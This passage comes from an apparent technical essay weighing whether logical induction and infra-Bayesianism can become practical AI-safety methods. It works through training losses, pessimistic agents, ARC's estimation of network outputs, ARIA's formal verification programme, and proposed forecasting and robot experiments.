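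The class of bettors can be large without requiring an impossible amount of data. Suppose a tester freezes the forecaster and measures the average profit of a million bettors, each trading at most one share per question. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, about 24,000 independent questions are enough to measure all of those averages to within 2 cents, with 99% confidence. Measuring a trillion bettors would take only about 41,000 questions, because the number of questions grows with the logarithm of the number of bettors.

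A network with 10,000 weights of 16 bits each has up to 2^160,000 possible settings, and the same calculation gives about 139 million questions. Networks usually need far fewer examples than such bounds suggest, but the bound is still a good reason to keep the bettors small.

Finding prices can take little computation when the questions are separate. A training step runs the forecaster forwards to get its output and backwards to work out how to change its weights, which together take roughly as much computation as three forward runs. If the bettor is a hundredth of the forecaster's size, finding one price by halving the range of possible prices ten times adds about 3%. Halving doesn't work for many related claims at once. The forecaster could instead output all their prices together, and training could push those prices towards values at which the bettor gains little.

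Those prices would only approximately defeat the bettor, but a guarantee can still hold when the prices are inexact. For example, the price finder in defensive forecasting might stop early and let the sceptic gain up to 50 cents a round. With the kernel described earlier, the same proof then limits the weighted errors to √(2T) instead of √T, which is 141 instead of 100 after 10,000 rounds. This proof assumes a fixed kernel and doesn't cover a neural network that changes its strategy as it trains. For such a network, the test on 24,000 new questions would give a weaker guarantee that holds only for questions of the same kind.

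The last requirement matters because a forecaster can't work on everything. Suppose it has 1,000 claims, gives 100 of them a probability of 50% and the rest 99%, and has time to settle 100. If its probabilities are well calibrated, settling a 50% claim removes an expected log loss of 1 bit, while settling a 99% claim removes about 0.08. Settling the 100 uncertain claims therefore removes 100 bits, compared with about 17 for 100 claims chosen at random. A practical rule would also have to account for how long each calculation takes and whether its answer helps with other claims.

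### Requirements for a descendant of infra-Bayesianism

| Requirement | Minimum standard | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| An uncertainty set from data | The set contains the truth at a stated rate in new environments | Rewards fall below the supposed minimum more often than stated |
| A compact representation | Storage doesn't grow with the agent's history | Adding members to the set increases caution without improving safety |
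| Planning over several steps | The guarantee remains useful for the length of the task | The guaranteed reward nears zero on tasks the agent usually completes |
| A control on caution | An operator can limit the average reward that the agent gives up | Simply refusing some tasks works equally well |

In infra-Bayesian work so far, the designer usually supplies the possible sets, as in Kosoy's bandit theory. A builder would need to get them from data, and data from one environment isn't enough. If a delivery robot gets through a door on 75 of 100 attempts, a standard 95% interval for its chance of success runs from about 67% to 83%. The interval allows for luck in those attempts, but not for the robot moving to a building with a different door.

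Suppose engineers instead measure the chance accurately in 20 buildings and use the range from the lowest to the highest. If a new building comes from the same population, its chance is equally likely to have any rank among the 21, so it lies inside the range with probability 19/21, or about 90%. The 90% figure still depends on the new building being similar to the others, but engineers can check it by holding some buildings back.

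Storing only the worst-case a-measures, as Aryal and colleagues do, is enough for bandits with a few arms. A neural network could have several output branches, each estimating a plan's value under one a-measure, and the agent would use the lowest estimate. That estimate would be biased downward. If ten branches have the same true value and independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest estimate averages about 0.15 too low, and with 100 branches about 0.25. The agent would become more cautious because its estimates were noisy, even where there was no danger.

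*Infra-Bayesian Logic* explores a formal language for infra-Bayesian hypotheses, partly so that an agent could give more weight to hypotheses with short descriptions. The researchers couldn't find a mathematical interpretation that worked for the most expressive version. One difficulty is that a tiny change to either of two hypotheses can greatly change the result of joining them with "and". A simpler version works on finite sets and can describe small decision problems, but it doesn't connect the hypotheses to a neural network.

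The same work gives an example of why long tasks are difficult. The world is expected to switch between two states at every step, the agent observes nothing, and Knightian uncertainty about each switch widens the range of possible probabilities over time. Suppose each switch happens with a probability between 90% and 100%, and nature can choose a different figure at each step. After ten steps, the guaranteed chance that the world is in the expected state is only about 55%. If the true figure were always 99%, that chance would be about 91%. Regular observations would help, and so would assuming that the same unknown figure applies at every step, though linking the steps makes planning harder.

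The control on caution is necessary because pure maximin may give up a lot for a small improvement in the worst case, as it did in the safe worlds of the trap bandit. Suppose an agent has three plans:

| Plan | Average reward in ordinary conditions | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −20 |
| B | 9.5 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 6 |

Maximin picks C, which gives up 3.5 on average to gain 1 in the worst case. An operator would probably prefer B. One simple control is to choose the plan with the best worst case among those whose average is within 10% of the highest, which here is B. But the operator then needs a set of ordinary tasks to measure the average on, and choosing them brings back some of the probability judgements that Knightian uncertainty was meant to avoid.

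### Changing the loss or the optimiser

Several routes might lead to a method that meets these requirements. In the 2025 online discussion, the commenter, probably Cole Wyeth, expected a competitive version of infra-Bayesianism to look like a partly justified change to how developers fine-tune language-model agents. The change might alter the loss function, the optimiser or the software around the model, so that the agent generalises more cautiously to new situations.

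For logical induction, a developer could add the bettor's profit to the ordinary log loss:

total loss = log loss on claims with known answers + μ × bettor's profit from contradictions on all claims

where μ sets the importance of the second term. Where answers are available, log loss already rewards accurate probabilities, so the extra term may add little. But nobody needs the answer to notice that a claim and its negation have probabilities of 50% and 60%. The second term could therefore train the forecaster on claims that nobody has settled, and any improvement would probably come from there.

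An infra-Bayesian version could use several output branches to estimate an agent's value, include the offsets from the infra-Bayesian update in those estimates, and train the agent on the lowest one. Developers already use worst-case training methods to add pessimism to language-model training, sometimes with better results, but these methods don't test the offsets.

The commenter acknowledged that this route might keep few of the theorems and carry over only a general pessimism about uncertainty. This is the route's main weakness, because a proof about an exact minimum over a known set doesn't automatically apply to a network trained by gradient descent to approximate that minimum. Kosoy replied that she doesn't usually regard a safer language-model agent as a viable way to align AI.

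### Model-based agents and transparent learners

Abram Demski told the commenter that his proposal showed a lack of imagination. Developers now often turn language models into agents by rewarding whole chains of reasoning that lead to good results. Demski compared this to model-free reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns what to do without separately learning how its environment works. He suggested neural architectures that would be close to current ones but resemble model-based reinforcement learning, and called the idea very speculative.

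A model-based agent predicts the results of possible actions, evaluates those results and picks a plan. Separating prediction from evaluation would give infra-Bayesianism an obvious role, since designers could replace the single predicted result with a set of possible results. It could also make the agent easier to inspect, because people could compare its predictions with what happened.

The pessimism might be useful here for another reason. A planner that compares many plans tends to choose one whose value it has overestimated. If 1,000 plans are equally good and the errors in their estimated values are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate will be about 0.32 too high on average. Pessimism could offset some of this by lowering the estimates. Errors also accumulate over a plan, and a model that is right 99% of the time per step is right throughout a 100-step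 plan only about 37% of the time.

Demski gave no experimental results, and the commenter doubted that such a system could quickly catch up with language models. He thought having agents make decisions through sequence prediction was important to current methods. He also doubted that explicitly Bayesian "glass-box" methods, whose reasoning people can inspect, would soon compete with huge opaque models at tasks such as predicting text. He was considering only the next two years or so, and he accepted that a correct theory of agency might make much more possible.

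His doubts seem justified for a transparent system that must replace a language model entirely. They are weaker against a hybrid, in which an opaque network makes predictions and a smaller, transparent system compares them and chooses a plan. But a hybrid is only partly transparent. If the network wrongly gives a plan a 1% chance of causing harm, people can see that the planner used that figure but not why the network produced it. The commenter also thought that model-based reinforcement learning might be bad for transparency by default, though an architecture inspired by infra-Bayesianism might do better.

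### Estimating what a network does without running it

The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, takes a different approach to logical uncertainty. Once engineers have fixed a network's weights and specified the distribution of its inputs, its average output is a mathematical fact, but calculating it exactly is usually too hard. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate it from the weights without running the network on any inputs. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which each layer feeds the next.)

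Suppose a unit in the first layer adds 0.6 times one input to 0.8 times another, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the inputs are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the sum follows the same bell curve, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The unit's average output is therefore exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating that average by running the unit on 10,000 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.006.

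In later layers, the values no longer follow exact bell curves. Wu and colleagues carry approximate averages, variances and covariances from each layer to the next, plus as many higher-order corrections as the computing budget allows. They prove that, for networks with random weights and a fixed depth, if the accuracy target is strict enough, the best version of this method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, though the experiments mainly use the positive-or-zero rule above.

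On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The versions that tracked the most corrections did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers.

The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues estimated the chance that an output would pass a high threshold, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 sampled runs. Their typical error was under 30% even for events with a probability of about one in 570,000. Only about one in a hundred batches of 5,695 samples would contain such an event, so sampling would nearly always give an estimate of zero.

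Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes subjective probability as the best guess of a smart gambler with limited computing power, which is very close to the idea behind logical induction. Its example is estimating how many numbers below 2^30 have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds that 530 have an even number and 470 an odd number. Sampling suggests a 6% surplus of even cases among all the numbers. ARC's kind of estimate presumes that each unchecked number is equally likely to be either case, so it counts only the surplus of 60 already found, which is about 0.000006% of the total. This estimate needs no proof that the presumption is true, but it will be wrong if the numbers follow a pattern it leaves out.

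These estimators meet some of the requirements for a descendant of logical induction, since they have known error rates and can run with little compute. But they estimate one quantity at a time and don't stop a bettor from exploiting contradictions between many claims. The centre traces them to older work on heuristic estimation, so their success wouldn't be much evidence for logical induction.

The largest obstacle is that the results apply to random networks, while people use trained ones. Training can create unusual patterns that matter a great deal but that the estimator would miss. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* calls random networks the "base case" and proposes giving the estimator extra information about these patterns, updated at each training step. It also reports that the current programs often take longer to run than sampling, despite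 doing less arithmetic. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a tiny network to imitate a random one, but ordinary training was slightly more efficient.

*Competing with sampling* (Alignment Research Center, 2025) sets a standard for solving the problem. For every training procedure, a second procedure should be able to watch the training and write an explanation of the resulting network, taking at most a constant multiple of the training time. Given that explanation, an estimator should match the accuracy of sampling in the same running time. The centre reported substantial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained, but not a full solution. According to a later account by one of its researchers, the team still doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find and use the structure such an explanation would describe. The team has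 also spent little time on real-world data.

Researchers at the centre had previously tested ways of estimating low probabilities on more complicated models. According to *Low probability estimation*, methods that used a model's internals beat naive sampling, and the team then moved to simpler networks to develop the theory. Paul Christiano has since returned to lead the centre, and in *Returning to ARC* (2026) he gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks explanations of network behaviour very likely exist, but puts the odds that finding them is tractable at less than even. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that this will be clear within 6 to 12 months.

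### World models for formal verification

In formal verification, engineers describe a system and a safety requirement in a mathematical language, then look for a proof that the system satisfies the requirement. A simple program can check the proof even if a complicated AI system found it. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, supports this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme.

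According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's theory teams are developing languages that can represent different kinds of uncertainty and "soundly over approximate" many real situations. An over-approximation includes everything the real system could do, and possibly some things it couldn't. A credal set is a natural way to provide one. If the chance that the delivery robot gets through a door on any attempt is always at least 60%, an engineer can prove that the probability of three failures in a row is at most 0.4³, or 6.4%. The proof holds even if the chance varies between attempts, and nobody has to choose a prior.

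The proof doesn't show that the 60% figure is right. If the real chance is 50%, three failures in a row have a probability of 12.5%, and the proof is misleading about the robot even though its mathematics is valid. Widening the range makes such mistakes less likely, but if it is too wide the engineer can't prove anything useful. A usable descendant of infra-Bayesianism would first have to provide a way to find the right range, which verification doesn't do.

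In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had stopped selecting teams for a phase of machine learning research because its staff expected many of the necessary AI capabilities to arrive soon without the programme's help. It expanded the work on mathematical tools and, according to a later update in *Safeguarded AI*, shifted its main applications from physical systems to cybersecurity. The second version of its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* describes an open-source toolkit that would let large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified work.

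The move to cybersecurity may make imprecise probability less important to the programme, because a program's code describes its behaviour much more exactly than any description of a robot in a building can. The theory teams plan to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages. That could help people write down infra-Bayesian hypotheses, but it wouldn't show that an infra-Bayesian agent performs well.

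### An experiment on forecasting slow programs

For logical induction, testers could also use the test on slow programs suggested earlier to compare training methods, if the questions were logically related. For example, they could include whether an output is divisible by 2, whether it is divisible by 3, and whether it is divisible by 6. Testers would withhold some families of programs and at least one type of logical relation from training.

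The new method would add a small betting network to the forecaster and penalise the forecaster for the bettor's profits, including profits from contradictory forecasts on unanswered questions. The baselines would be the same forecaster trained only on log loss and an ensemble of smaller forecasters. Each method would get the same total amount of computation, which would cover training the bettor and running programs to obtain answers. The baselines have no bettor to train, so they could use that computation to obtain more answers. Each method would also get the same number of trial runs for choosing its settings.

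The main measure would be log loss on the withheld families. Suppose the difference between two methods has a standard deviation of half a bit per question. With 40,000 independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.0025 bits, so an improvement of 0.01 bits would be fairly clear. The testers would then freeze all the forecasters and train new bettors on the withheld type of relation to see whether consistency had carried over to it.

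If the new method failed to beat the better baseline by at least 0.01 bits, that would count against this use of logical induction. If it was more consistent but no more accurate, it might still be useful where contradictions do harm, but its performance as a forecaster wouldn't justify the resources it uses. If new bettors could profit from it as much as from the baselines, the learned tests would have the same weakness as the corrections to 2024 language models.

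### An experiment on robots in unfamiliar buildings

A test of infra-Bayesianism needs a task with several steps, environments the agent hasn't seen, and events that force it to replan. A simulated delivery robot could train in 200 buildings with different doors, lifts and corridors, then make deliveries in 2,000 new ones, where it would discover blocked routes along the way and have to change its plan. In a separate set of buildings, people would learn the robot's policy and respond to it, for example by holding a door only if the robot usually waited for them. Those buildings would test the clearest difference between infra-Bayesianism and existing worst-case methods.

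The infra-Bayesian robot would learn its uncertainty set from the training buildings and use the full update rule, including offsets. It would compete with three baselines:

- a robot that maximises its average reward
- an ensemble of world models that acts on a pessimistic combination of their estimates
- a copy of the infra-Bayesian robot that conditions each model separately, without offsets

All four would have the same computing budget for training and planning. Testers would use another group of buildings to adjust how cautious the last two baselines and the infra-Bayesian robot were, so that each earned about 2% less reward on average than the first baseline. Otherwise, a robot could look safer just by attempting fewer deliveries.

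The researchers would compare each robot's average delivery rate in the 5% of new buildings where it did worst, which is 100 buildings. If delivery rates in those buildings have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, each average has a standard error of about one point, and a gap of three points between robots would be reasonably good evidence. Before the main test, the researchers should run the infra-Bayesian robot in simple buildings where its set definitely contains the truth. If its reward fell below the guaranteed minimum there, they would need to fix the program before drawing conclusions about the theory.

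If the infra-Bayesian robot did no better than the ensemble in the worst buildings, including those where people respond to its policy, that would be substantial evidence against using the theory for agents of this kind. If it beat the ensemble but only matched the copy without offsets, the credal set would explain the improvement, and the infra-Bayesian update rule would have added nothing.
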